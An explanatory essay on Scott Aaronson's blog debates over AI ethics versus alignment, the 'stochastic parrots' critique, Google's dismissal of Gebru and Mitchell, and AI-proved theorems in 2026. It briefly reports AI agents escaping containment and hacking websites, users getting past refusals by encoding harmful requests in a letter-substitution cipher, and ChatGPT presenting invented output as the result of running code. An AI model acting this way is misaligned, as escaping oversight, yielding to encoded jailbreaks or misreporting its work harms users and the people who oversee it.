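# Scott Aaronson's blog on AI ethics, "stochastic parrots" and the quarrel with AI alignment

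## The two camps as Aaronson described them

Scott Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin. He mostly researches quantum computing, and for about two decades he has written about it and many other subjects on his blog, Shtetl-Optimized. Between November 2022 and April 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, he returned several times to a quarrel between two camps that worry about artificial intelligence. The AI ethics camp is concerned mainly with harms from AI that already exists, such as bias, misinformation, exploitation and concentrated corporate power. The AI alignment camp mainly wants to make very capable AI pursue goals that humans would accept, so that it does not destroy or disempower them. Aaronson asked why the two camps did not join forces, and he wanted one research field for all of these worries. He also attacked the view, common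 in AI ethics, that language models are mere "stochastic parrots".

Aaronson uses "AI safety" for both camps, though many writers use it only for the alignment side. The systems in dispute are mostly large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI's GPT series is the best-known example.

In June 2022, Aaronson announced in *OpenAI!* that he was taking a year's leave from the university to work on the theory of AI safety at OpenAI. He stayed for two years, according to the World Science Festival's speaker profile *Scott Aaronson*. He told his readers that the company was a for-profit business with investors and competitors, and that he had signed a non-disclosure agreement. A critic could object that Aaronson, who would soon be arguing with AI ethicists, worked for a firm that sold the kind of model they were attacking, and that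 there were things about those models he could not say. Aaronson himself raised a related worry, that OpenAI might want his name more than his results. He answered that he couldn't prove otherwise and that his work would have to speak for itself.

Aaronson's next backer was on the alignment side of the quarrel. In *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, he announced a grant from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with a programme on risks from advanced AI, to build an alignment theory group in Austin. Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, lists the grant at $1,650,000 over three years. The funding is a good reason to check his account of AI ethics against what people in that field have written, though it doesn't make his account wrong.

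### The parrot paper and Google

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, coined the phrase "stochastic parrots", which Aaronson kept coming back to. Emily Bender is a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, co-led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell and was already known for research showing that facial recognition software works worse on women and people of colour. Their paper, written with Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, asks whether language models had grown too big. On their account, a language model is a "stochastic parrot" because it strings words together by probability without reference to meaning. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had got Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson (2026) used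 the phrase as a joke in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, and a number of people on social media missed the irony and criticised him for belittling the models.

The fourth name on the paper's author list is "Shmargaret Shmitchell", of "The Aether". According to the acknowledgments, seven people did the work, but their employer made some of them take their names off. Bender (2022) credited Mitchell under her real name in the lecture slides *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* and added the three missing authors: Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson.

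Gebru and Google agree that the dispute began when the company asked her to withdraw the paper after it had been submitted to a conference, as Fortune (2020) reported. According to Fast Company, Google would also have accepted removing its own employees' names. The two sides' emails, published in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, differ on what happened next. Gebru told an internal mailing list that she had sent the paper to more than thirty researchers for comment and had told the company's PR and policy staff about it before writing began. By her account, a senior manager then called a meeting at a few hours' notice and ordered her to retract the paper by the following week. She was allowed to hear the objections read from a confidential document but not to know who had written them.

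Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that reviewers had one day with the paper instead of the required two weeks, and that it omitted recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He wrote that Gebru had set conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone he had consulted, that she had said she would leave if they weren't met, and that Google was accepting her resignation.

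Gebru said she had asked to settle a last date after her holiday, and that Google cut off her email before she got back. She also said, according to Fortune, that her managers ended her employment immediately, citing her message to the mailing list. If both accounts are roughly accurate, Gebru offered to leave on certain terms and Google removed her on others, which is closer to a firing than Dean described in his email. His scholarly objection also met some doubt inside the company. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said reviewers had always checked his own submissions for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review (MIT Technology Review, *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*, 2020).

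Nobody disputes that Google fired Mitchell in February 2021. According to Kahn (2021), in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, the company said she had taken confidential documents and other employees' private data off its network. Mitchell said she had used software to search emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru. Both may well be describing the same act. On the day of the firing, Google's chief executive passed on to staff the head of research's admission that Gebru's case "should have been handled with more sensitivity".

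By the time Aaronson joined OpenAI, two of the best-known people in AI ethics had lost their jobs at a large AI company, in a dispute that began with a paper criticising the technology the company was building.

### The lecture

In November 2022 Aaronson spoke to the effective altruism club at his university. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Many people in AI alignment belong to it or came through it, so the audience was not neutral. The audience was also unhappy, because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was one of the movement's main donors, had collapsed the week before.

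In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Aaronson introduced himself as a newcomer with five months on the subject. He said one of the things he had to learn was that "AI ethics" and "AI alignment", which sound nearly synonymous to an outsider, are "two communities that despise each other". He compared them to the rival Judean liberation fronts in Monty Python. In his June post he had already described the two as "at each other's throats", though he held what he called a possibly naïve belief that they sat at two ends of one continuum.

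Aaronson warned that his definitions would "oversimplify radically". AI ethics, he told the students, means worrying mainly about current AIs "being racist or things like that". Text from the internet includes plenty of racist invective, so a model trained on it may respond to a racist prompt with more of the same, because its designers built it to continue text. More generally, he added, people in AI ethics worry that greedy companies will use machine learning to get even richer.

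In the lecture, Aaronson described AI alignment as the belief that the main problem is a superintelligent AI killing everyone. He told the usual story, in which someone puts an AI in charge of a paperclip factory and tells it to make as many paperclips as it can. The AI is much cleverer than any human, so it invents a molecular nanotechnology and converts the whole solar system into paperclips. Telling the AI not to do this wouldn't be enough, because the owner would also have to think of every other disastrous shortcut and forbid those too. In a world with many powerful AIs, a disaster could happen if just one person forgot one prohibition.

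Aaronson offered two explanations for the hostility between the camps. The first is that each feels the other is completely missing the point. The second is that people in AI ethics are almost all on the political left, while people in AI alignment are often centrists or libertarians. He placed himself in a "reform" wing of alignment. Three months later, in *Should GPT exist?*, he described the concerns of AI ethics more broadly, as "bias, misinformation, and corporate greed", but he still wrote that the two camps despised each other and agreed "on almost nothing".

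### How much of the sketch survives

*Views on AI aren’t binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes the same two camps in much more detail, to persuade readers not to divide people this way. It starts with the stereotypes. The stereotypical ethics person cares about social harms, traces them to prejudice and inequality more than to code, thinks the excitement about AI is hype, and holds developers responsible for what they build. The stereotypical alignment person cares about human extinction, treats it as a technical problem of getting human goals into a machine, thinks the excitement is justified, and sees developers as partly trapped by races between companies and between states. Aaronson's shorter definitions recognisably match these stereotypes.

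The hostility is real. Bristow and colleagues collected complaints from AI ethics that alignment researchers don't explain how AI would pose an existential risk (a risk of human extinction or something equally permanent), that they come from a narrow and privileged slice of society, and that they draw money and attention away from people whom AI is hurting now. People on the alignment side complain that ethics researchers dismiss the danger with words like "fearmongering" instead of arguments, and that fixing bias alone may be rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. That is Aaronson's first explanation, almost word for word. The three writers also withheld some of their references and thanked none of their advisers by name, because they judged the topic too sensitive. Still, they think the press and social media exaggerate the conflict, and "despise" probably fits the people who fight in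 public better than it fits everyone in either field.

Aaronson's second explanation, politics, is shakier. Bristow and colleagues point out that some people on the left and some on the right take uncontrollable AI seriously, and some on each side don't. This doesn't quite contradict him, since a belief can be spread across the political spectrum even if the researchers who work on it are not. But neither he nor they counted anybody. Bristow and colleagues suggest a difference in values instead. Alignment research leans utilitarian and tries to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics research leans egalitarian and gives priority to those who already carry most of the burdens. An outsider could easily see this as a disagreement between the left and the centre.

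Both of his explanations leave out grievance. One complaint on their list is that companies have punished people for speaking up about the harms of algorithms, often the same companies that now spend heavily on alignment or at least talk about it. After what happened to Gebru and Mitchell, an ethics researcher could distrust a safety researcher employed by an AI company even if the two agreed about the dangers of a superintelligent AI.

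The two camps also disagree about at least one factual question, which Bristow and colleagues call arguably one of the roots of their other disagreements. People in alignment generally think that, if progress continues, someone will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control, while people in ethics think the chance of that in the foreseeable future is negligible or nil. How urgent the matter is, where the money should go, and even whether the other side is arguing in good faith all depend on the answer. Evidence can help settle this question, and some has appeared since. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalled that computer scientists used to say they would panic once AI agents broke out of containment and hacked websites, or once AI solved major mathematical problems, and wrote that these things had now happened. An agent that escapes a test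 environment is still far from one that nobody can ever stop, but such escapes make it harder to defend calling the chance negligible than it was in 2022.

The two camps share several views, contrary to the claim that they agree on almost nothing. Bristow and colleagues found that both doubt AI companies will take ethics seriously, blame competitive pressure and weak accountability, want regulation, and support many of the same proposals. Aaronson's own work is an example of this overlap. Bender and colleagues worried about machines writing term papers and extremist propaganda, and asked whether developers could watermark the output of language models to make it detectable. Aaronson's main contribution at OpenAI was a statistical watermark for text, meant to discourage cheating and mass-produced propaganda. OpenAI never deployed it, partly, Aaronson later wrote, for fear that customers would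 leave, which is the kind of competitive pressure that both camps blame.

Aaronson's biggest error was his one-line summary of AI ethics. Bender and colleagues write a lot about bias, but they begin with carbon emissions and financial cost, and go on to undocumented data, misdirected research and text for which nobody is accountable. The phrase "racist AI" also places the fault in the output, where a filter might catch it, and Aaronson's lecture went straight on to GPT's content filters. Bender and colleagues had already explained why filters worried them, using the example of a large training set whose makers removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex. They argue that such filtering weakens the influence of online spaces LGBTQ people have built for themselves, because some of the banned words are in ordinary use there. They object to who chooses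 what goes into a model and who answers for what comes out. Aaronson's aside about greedy companies is closer to that objection than his opening line, and his February 2023 wording is closer still. But it leaves out their complaint to fellow researchers, that the field was putting its effort into ever larger models when it could have been trying to understand the ones it had.

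## Whether "stochastic parrot" describes what language models do

The argument behind the parrot metaphor appeared a year before the metaphor, in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). In that paper, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system that learns only from text can't learn what the text means. They use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or pixels, and "meaning" for a relation between form and something outside language. They write this relation as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, roughly what a speaker wants to get across by using e. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. They define a language model strictly, as a system that learns only by predicting strings of text. Because that text contains expressions but not the intents behind them, they conclude that the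 model can't learn how the two are related.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages over an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics, and after a while it can predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but its reply, "Cool idea, great job!", is convincing because B used to say that a lot. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus can't help. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

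A accepted the reply about the catapult because people who write English usually mean something by it. Bender and colleagues made this the centre of their account in 2021. They argue that people read any text by picturing whoever wrote it and what that person wants to say, and can't help doing so even when nobody meant the text. In one of their examples, GPT-3 continues an exchange about a Russian mercenary group with a long paragraph on the commander's career. They call such text "seemingly coherent" because they think the reader supplies the coherence. They therefore call a language model a parrot that stitches forms together "haphazardly".

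Some experimental evidence supported this at the time. BERT, a Google model from 2018, did surprisingly well on a test of whether it could follow an argument. Two researchers then added altered copies of the questions, each with one piece negated, so that cue words no longer predicted the answer, and BERT's accuracy fell to chance.

None of this implies that a model can only repeat what it has read. The octopus writes sentences that B never wrote, and Bender and colleagues mention the recovery of memorised training text separately. But the phrase came to mean something simpler, that language models regurgitate their training data and can't produce anything new. Bender has contributed to this. She told TIME that anyone who wants a machine-learning system to pick up things its training data lacks is "expecting magic". In a lecture at Harvey Mudd College, reported in The Student Life's *Emily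 Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she said that when a model's output is correct "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. These claims about what models can do are much easier to test than a claim about meaning.

### The zebra and the cheetah

In his 2022 lecture, Aaronson challenged the simpler claim, which he attributed to sceptics, that GPT regurgitates its training data and has no original thoughts. He said these sceptics like to collect commonsense questions that it gets wrong. One of his own favourites was whether a four-legged zebra or a two-legged cheetah would win a race. GPT-3 answered very confidently that the cheetah would. This is just the mistake one would expect from a parrot. People have often written that cheetahs are fast, but hardly anyone has written about cheetahs with two legs, and the model followed the common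 pattern even though the word "two-legged" should have changed the answer.

Aaronson didn't dispute the examples, but he said they stop holding as models improve. GPT-3 very often got right the questions that GPT-2 had failed, and GPT-3.5, the next public model, often got right those that GPT-3 had failed. He therefore called it "extremely risky" to base a case against AI on such failures, since another tenfold increase in scale might fix them and the critic would have to change the standard again.

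This has held up very well as a warning, but it was thin evidence. He gave no counts and didn't say whether GPT-3.5 got the zebra question right. Well-known trick questions also spread online, where later models can pick up the answers. And GPT-3.5 wasn't simply a larger GPT-3. As he mentioned, it incorporated InstructGPT, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from human judgments about whether an answer did what was asked, information the octopus never had.

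He took another objection more seriously, that the training text might run out. Developers had already used most of the text on the public internet, and he wasn't sure whether adding YouTube and TikTok would make a model smarter or dumber. He said developers could often get more out of the same text by using more computing power, but he left the question open. He guessed that in maybe five years people like him would be using these models as research assistants, at the very least to prove the lemmas (minor steps) in their papers. That guess was too cautious, as in September 2026 he wrote that he didn't expect ever again to prove a theorem because anyone needed him to.

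### What better answers can refute

If a later model gets every such question right, someone who agrees with Bender and Koller can reply that it is still only manipulating form, just more skilfully. Their argument is about what the training data contains, which test scores don't change.

But Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", and the bear was their example of one. Current models can give usable advice about bears, since people have written a great deal about them. A defender can say that the test wasn't sensitive enough, but then has to name one that would be. Without such a test, a claim about what these machines can't do becomes a decision about how to use the word "meaning". So better performance doesn't refute the argument, but it removes most of an outsider's reasons to care whether the argument is right.

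Its premise also no longer describes the models people use. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) says that the term described models that had only learned to predict internet text, and that today's models are nothing like them. Bender and Koller's own example shows why this matters. They imagine a model that learns from all the Java code published on GitHub but never sees a compiler or any program's inputs and outputs. They take a program's meaning to be the function from its inputs to its outputs, which this model never sees. Developers now routinely supply this missing information by having a model write code, running the code, and rewarding the model if it works. The 2020 argument doesn't rule out that such a model learns what programs mean.

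Some of the metaphor's defenders doubt that the extra connections help. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, goes through the 2021 definition sentence by sentence and considers a model that looks up whether a train has left. He thinks the lookup makes the model more useful but doesn't change much about meaning, because the model receives the state of the train as more text. A person who checks the timetable also gets text, but has presumably had experience of trains. Salvaggio has the most trouble accepting the statement that a model's text isn't grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind, since a whole industry now adjusts these models to suit an imagined reader.

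Bender and Mitchell both returned to the metaphor in 2026, Mitchell under the title *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*. The 2021 definition applies to language models, not to AI in general, and Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "AI" doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies at all. A defender of the definition can therefore argue that a product combining a language model with search tools, a compiler and a proof checker isn't just a language model, so its successes don't count against the definition. But the definition then explains little about the products that most people have in mind when they use the phrase.

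*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on a web forum, says the critique has been refuted on some interpretations but is still valid on others, and blames the confusion on the lack of a clear definition. The verdict seems right, but the blame is unfair to Bender and Koller, who defined both form and meaning with some care, even though nobody defined the slogan.

### The lookup table

In *I Had A Dream*, a post from January 2026, Aaronson describes a dream in which a fellow computer science professor shakes him by the shoulders and makes the regurgitation charge. She says that looking up the right response in a table of human answers isn't AI, even if the table holds the whole internet. A neural network that predicts the next word, she argues, just slices up the table and recombines it statistically to disguise what is going on.

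He tries to reply that the number of possible questions grows exponentially, but she cuts him off. His reply is a good one. A vocabulary of ten thousand words allows 10^80 strings of twenty words, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many to store. A model that usually gives a sensible answer to a question nobody has asked before must be computing the answer somehow.

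The professor partly concedes this when she brings in the neural network, and by then the two hardly disagree about the mechanism. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that two old ideas turned out to be basically right: that intelligence is about prediction, and that prediction is about compression. Compression here means finding ever shorter programs that reproduce the data. The length of the shortest such program is called the data's Kolmogorov complexity. A program much shorter than the text it reproduces must have captured regularities in that text. The professor would call the result just a compressed table, while Aaronson thinks that good enough compression is a large part of intelligence.

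In the comments on the January post, John Schilling wrote that a table made by slicing and recombining the internet can never be smarter than the internet. Another reader, Nadbor, replied with the example of a sentence in which someone reports multiplying two large random primes, gives the product, and then names the primes. The writer starts with the primes, but a predictor sees the product first and has to factor it, which is much harder. So a perfect predictor of human text would need abilities that the humans who wrote the text didn't have. The example shows only what training rewards, and no model is a perfect predictor, but it does refute the inference that a model can't do more than we can because it learned from our text.

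### Proofs that nobody had written

An open problem is a fair test of regurgitation because there is no known proof to copy. One that AI solved in 2026 was the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. Roughly, the conjecture is that if a low-degree polynomial in yes-or-no variables takes values between 0 and 1 and isn't close to constant, then at least one variable has a substantial influence on it. A proof would rule out a class of large quantum speed-ups on random inputs. Aaronson (2026) recalled in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he had blogged in 2019 about an attempted solution that turned out to be fallacious. The models may well have been trained on that failed attempt.

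A month earlier, OpenAI had released 722 papers on 372 open problems at once. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) singled out a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for a range of optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than one of the main methods is very hard. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

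A weaker form of the regurgitation claim is that the models only recombine what people have already done, and some of the results fit it fairly well. Everyone involved agrees that the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids, built on an approach pioneered by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The November proofs of VP ≠ VNP are a mixed case. They concern the permanent of an n-by-n matrix, which is the determinant without the minus signs. A computer can find the determinant with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with n, and Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that this is impossible for the permanent.

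Anthropic's proof shows that the number must grow at least like exp(c·(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c. OpenAI's proof, released the same day, gives a bound of the same form with the exponent 5/4 instead of 4/3. Since n^k equals exp(k·log n), both bounds eventually exceed every fixed power of n. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) described both proofs, from what little he understood so far, as a highly nontrivial compression step followed by diagonalization, which he called "the oldest trick in the book". Neither proof used geometric complexity theory, a research programme developed for a closely related question.

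Other results are hard to describe as recombination. Moshkovitz found that the Unique Games proof rests on a "completely new bizarre code", unlike either of the codes she would have expected. Aaronson also listed a faster method for multiplying matrices that takes a completely different approach from earlier ones, and an answer to a problem he had posed with Greg Kuperberg in 2007 that was the opposite of what most experts expected. A model that echoed the opinions in its training text would have got that answer wrong. Human mathematicians also reuse old methods most of the time, so even if "stitching together" may describe the proofs that do this, "haphazardly" is inaccurate.

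"Just by chance" does not describe what the models do either. The October papers did contain mistakes. Grossman (2026), in *Mathslopapocalypse*, cites a report that OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day and revised 14 more, and says the checking had only begun. But many of the year's results come with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In November Aaronson noted that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had been retracted. Throwing away bad guesses cannot explain this success, because a checker can only pass a proof that something has found, and random guessing would never find a proof hundreds of pages long. Aaronson (2026) pointed out in May that readers could see how a model reached an earlier result, on a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, by following its chain of thought, the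 working it writes out before it answers.

### Understanding after the proofs

Lean also undercuts the 2021 explanation of why model text seems to make sense. On that account a generous reader supplies the coherence, but a proof checker doesn't fill in anything that is missing. When the October papers came out, humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs, so their correctness can't have come from readers. The Unique Games paper was the reverse of fluent nonsense, since it had a Lean certificate but was hard to read. Moshkovitz told her husband that it read as if someone on psychedelics had written it, that it was "horribly written", and that she couldn't get through it without AI help.

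Her complaints give some support to another part of the parrot argument. The paper mentioned earlier results by name without explaining why they applied, and its citations were often irrelevant. A text might look like this if its author had no picture of the reader, and Bender and colleagues said that language models have none, though some human mathematicians also write this way. But when she asked OpenAI's model Astra to state two properties of one component of the proof, it gave reasonable versions, combining claims scattered throughout the paper. Bender and Koller define understanding a request as recovering what the person who made it wanted, and the model seems to have done so here.

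A proof can't settle whether models understand in any stronger sense than that. Salvaggio's comparison is that a dog can go to church but can't be Catholic. Aaronson also leaves the question partly open. He calls consciousness and subjective experience "extremely mysterious", and claims only that models have become convincing and world-changing in conversation. He would ask the professor in his dream what true intelligence is, and how she knows that brains do something fundamentally different at the lowest level.

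Joshua Zelinsky, another commenter on that post, offered a partial answer. Early users could get around a model's refusal of a harmful request by writing the request in a simple letter-substitution code. A person who decoded it would still find it repugnant. Zelinsky took this as a sign that models lack some of the ways people form goals, though he allowed that more training might remove the difference. This is better evidence than the zebra example because it concerns how a model's abilities fit together and doesn't depend on the model failing at any one of them.

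Some critics no longer dispute what language models can do. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, keep the parrot metaphor but ask "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost", and what people lose when they hand over their thinking, rather than whether the models work. Mathematical results don't bear on those questions. In a related footnote, Bender and colleagues had suggested distinguishing real communicative intent from mere control over a model's output by asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. OpenAI accepted some of that accountability when it withdrew three of its papers. The withdrawal didn't change how much mathematics the model understood, so accountability and understanding need separate arguments.

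## Whether a system can be both useless and dangerous

Some people who called language models parrots also called them dangerous and wanted them restrained. In three posts between February and April 2023, Aaronson argued that these two views were hard to reconcile. He suspected that people held both because they had a low opinion of the public.

### The charge

Aaronson first made the charge in February, the same week that Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT, produced declarations of love for a New York Times reporter. He noticed that people in AI ethics and in AI alignment were reaching the same conclusion, that companies should shut such models down or keep them from the public. He found this consistent for people in alignment, who thought GPT was dangerous because it worked so well. He had more trouble with people who called GPT a defective, overhyped product and were also terrified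 of it. Their position seemed to him to contain "a strong undercurrent of contempt for ordinary users", as if experts knew better than to trust a glorified autocomplete but everyone else would fall for it.

At the end of March, an open letter asked for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, Aaronson asked its signers four questions. In the fourth, he asked whether they had been ridiculing GPT as a stochastic parrot until about a week earlier and, if so, how they could now say it might be existentially dangerous. He added that if GPT-4 is dangerous because it is too stupid, as some of them claimed, then GPT-5 should be smarter and therefore safer, and companies should scale up as fast as they can. He wanted the signers to say so if they were instead worried that GPT-4 is too smart.

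The April post was a reply to Hans Holander, a commenter who kept telling him that GPT was a hoax. Aaronson, in *Quips are what I’ve got*, answered that in that case nobody needed a pause. People would soon find the models useless and give them up, and a pause would only put off the day. In the comments he broke the argument into three beliefs, roughly as follows:

1. Language models produce only rubbish, and it is laughable to expect intelligence from them.
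2. Language models are so dangerous that governments must regulate or ban them immediately.
3. Most people are fools who will fall for a worthless scam unless the government protects them.

He said that anyone who believes the models are both rubbish and dangerous also seems to need the belief about fools, though they usually don't state it.

A reader using the name De Morgan objected that it is just as hard to believe that the models are both a "galactic leap" and benign. Aaronson replied that he actually thought they were either a galactic leap or relatively benign, and told the reader to apply De Morgan's law. Under that law, "A or B" is equivalent to "not both not-A and not-B". So he rules out a model that is both unimpressive and harmful, and a single example would refute him.

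### Replies from the comments

The first comment on the April post gave several examples of worthless things that do damage, including rain dances and Ponzi schemes. A Ponzi scheme is a good example because it is useless as an investment and ruins people, but it needs victims who believe in it. Aaronson said the comment illustrated his point nicely. Holander then accepted the belief about fools outright, writing that "most people are complete morons" who would either misuse the models or be harmed by them. So at least one of Aaronson's critics held the contemptuous view, although Holander denied that everything the models produce is rubbish.

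Tim McCormack had a better reply, because it didn't depend on people being foolish. He said that fake articles were already clogging search results and that scammers were using AI to imitate people's voices. A voice scam needs a good imitation, so that example doesn't quite refute Aaronson. But McCormack had given a clearer one in February, when he noted that the magazine Clarkesworld had stopped taking submissions because it was getting so many terrible stories written with GPT. The editors could tell that the stories were terrible but still had to deal with them, so the bad output did harm without deceiving anyone. Aaronson answered McCormack's April comment by saying that people adapt and that his watermarking and related work, he thought, could greatly reduce scams and misinformation. That is a sensible answer about how to reduce the harm, but it accepts that the harm exists.

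Seth Finkelstein complained that Aaronson interpreted every criticism of AI as a position on SkyNet, the system that makes war on humanity in the *Terminator* films. An AI that will never be more than a parrot can't become SkyNet, but it could be dangerous in other ways. Finkelstein also told a Soviet joke in which a man reports his missing parrot to the KGB because he wants it on record that he disagrees with everything it says.

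Aaronson had come closest to an answer under the March post, after John Baez protested that most signatories were probably worried about things much less extreme than extinction. Aaronson replied that if the worries are like those about the printing press or radio, a pause might or might not be a good idea, but it is hard to see it as a desperate necessity. This is a reasonable position, but it differs from the charge of inconsistency. Here Aaronson judges ordinary harms too small to justify an emergency halt, and someone who weighs them differently may be wrong but hasn't contradicted herself.

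### The harms in the 2021 paper

The charge doesn't fit even Bender and colleagues, who coined "stochastic parrots", because they didn't say that the models were useless. They granted that larger models had improved results on a wide range of tasks, but denied that the models understood language. They asked for more care over costs and training data and for research that didn't depend on size, rather than for a ban.

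The environmental harm described in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" doesn't depend on how well the model works. The paper cites an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. It also asks whether it is fair for people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, to suffer the environmental harm from ever larger English models when nobody is building similar ones for Dhivehi, the language spoken there. If the models were worthless, this complaint would be stronger, because no benefit would offset the emissions.

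A language model needs only a little ability to cause harm through bias. Internet text overrepresents young people and rich countries, as well as white supremacist and misogynistic views. A model that has picked up these biases only has to write well enough for somebody to use it, because a slur hurts even people who know that a machine produced it.

A system does need skill to cause harm through text that readers mistake for somebody's considered meaning. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warns that "applications that aim to believably mimic humans bring risk of extreme harms", a passage the programmer Simon Willison later quoted on his blog. Aaronson could fairly say that believable mimicry is impressive. But he couldn't find contempt for ordinary users here, because the paper says this kind of text can mislead "both NLP researchers and the general public".

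| Harm | What the model must do well | Who must be fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon emissions and cost | Nothing | Nobody |
| Slurs and stereotypes | Produce usable text | Nobody |
| Text mistaken for meaning | Write fluently, whether or not it is true | The reader |
| Imitation of real people | Imitate convincingly | The reader or listener |

In the comments on Aaronson's April post, a reader called fred reported asking ChatGPT for the largest prime number between two eighteen-digit numbers. It wrote a correct program for finding the answer, followed by a number formatted as the program's output. ChatGPT had made the number up, and it is divisible by 17. Primes of that size are about 41 apart on average, so the right answer had to be close to the top of the range. It is 15 below the top, and ChatGPT's number was almost 700 million below. Aaronson was suspicious at once and asked readers to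 check. But fred, who could program, thought at first that the system had run the code, and the correct code had made the invented output easier to believe. A system that writes correct code and then invents its output is not well described as either "rubbish" or "intelligent".

### A hiring screen

Alexis Hunt, commenting on the March post, mentioned programs that often screen job applicants badly and make existing biases worse. An invented example shows how Aaronson's three beliefs apply to such a case.

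Suppose a thousand equally qualified people apply for a job, half from group A and half from group B, and a program picks a hundred of them to interview. Its picks don't predict who would be good at the job, so it is useless for screening. A lottery would pick about fifty from each group. But the program slightly favours the sort of CV that people in group A tend to write, and it picks sixty from A and forty from B. Group B gets about ten fewer interviews than it would from a lottery. If two hundred employers use the program for similar jobs, group B loses about two thousand interviews, and many of the same people will lose out repeatedly because the program makes the same mistake every time.

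That is enough harm to justify regulating hiring programs, and it can happen without anyone being fooled by the program. The applicants never trusted it. The employer may know that it is poor and use it anyway, because reading a thousand applications is expensive and the mistakes harm people who end up working elsewhere or unemployed.

Hunt had made the general point in February, comparing harm from language models to pollution, which often has no identifiable victim either. Aaronson replied that religious conservatives also talk about "spiritual pollution", and asked whether there was at least statistical evidence that GPT was making the world worse. He was right to ask, but critics of hiring programs, unlike critics of modern morals, can provide such evidence by counting interviews.

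Hunt's remedy, on the other hand, helps Aaronson. The government shouldn't try to decide whether AI is safe enough for hiring, Hunt wrote, but should set a high standard for fair hiring and enforce it, whatever tools the employer uses. Pausing the training of larger models does nothing about a bad program that employers already have. (Hunt still saw a case for a pause, of about eighteen months, to give governments time to write the rules.)

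### Whether GPT-5 should be safer

A reader asked Aaronson whether he believed that smarter implies safer. He said he didn't believe it as a general rule. He claimed only that people who think language models are dangerous because they are stupid should expect them to become safer as they get smarter, "all else being equal".

This seems right for some harms. In the same thread, a reader linked to a Belgian news report about a man who took his own life after talking to a chatbot for weeks. Another reader answered that it is never clear what causes a suicide, and that a truly advanced AI could have directed the man to help. If so, the chatbot was dangerous partly because it was stupid.

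But all else usually isn't equal. The harm from wrong answers depends roughly on how often people use the system, multiplied by how often it is wrong and how often nobody catches the mistake. A better model is wrong less often, but people also use it more and check it less. Suppose the error rate falls from 20% to 2%, while use grows tenfold and the share of errors that go uncaught rises from a quarter to a half. The number of uncaught errors then doubles. Holander compared the models to unreliable airplanes approved for mass travel, and the comparison works because an unreliable airplane endangers passengers only if it can fly.

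Aaronson said in April 2023 that an unreliable tool is useful wherever it is easier to recognise a good answer than to produce one. The same tool can do a lot of damage where recognising a good answer is no easier. Holander quoted a report that the news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them. A competent editor can check an article on personal finance. OpenAI reportedly soon withdrew or revised about 2% of its October 2026 mathematics papers, but an error in one of those proofs is much harder for a reader to see. These error rates are not comparable, because the tasks are very different and the checking was far from finished.

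Better models also brought dangers that stupid ones never posed, such as the agents that broke out of containment in 2026. This wouldn't have surprised Aaronson in 2023, since he never thought stupidity was the main danger, but it is a problem for anyone whose only complaint was that the models were too stupid.

### Whom the argument catches

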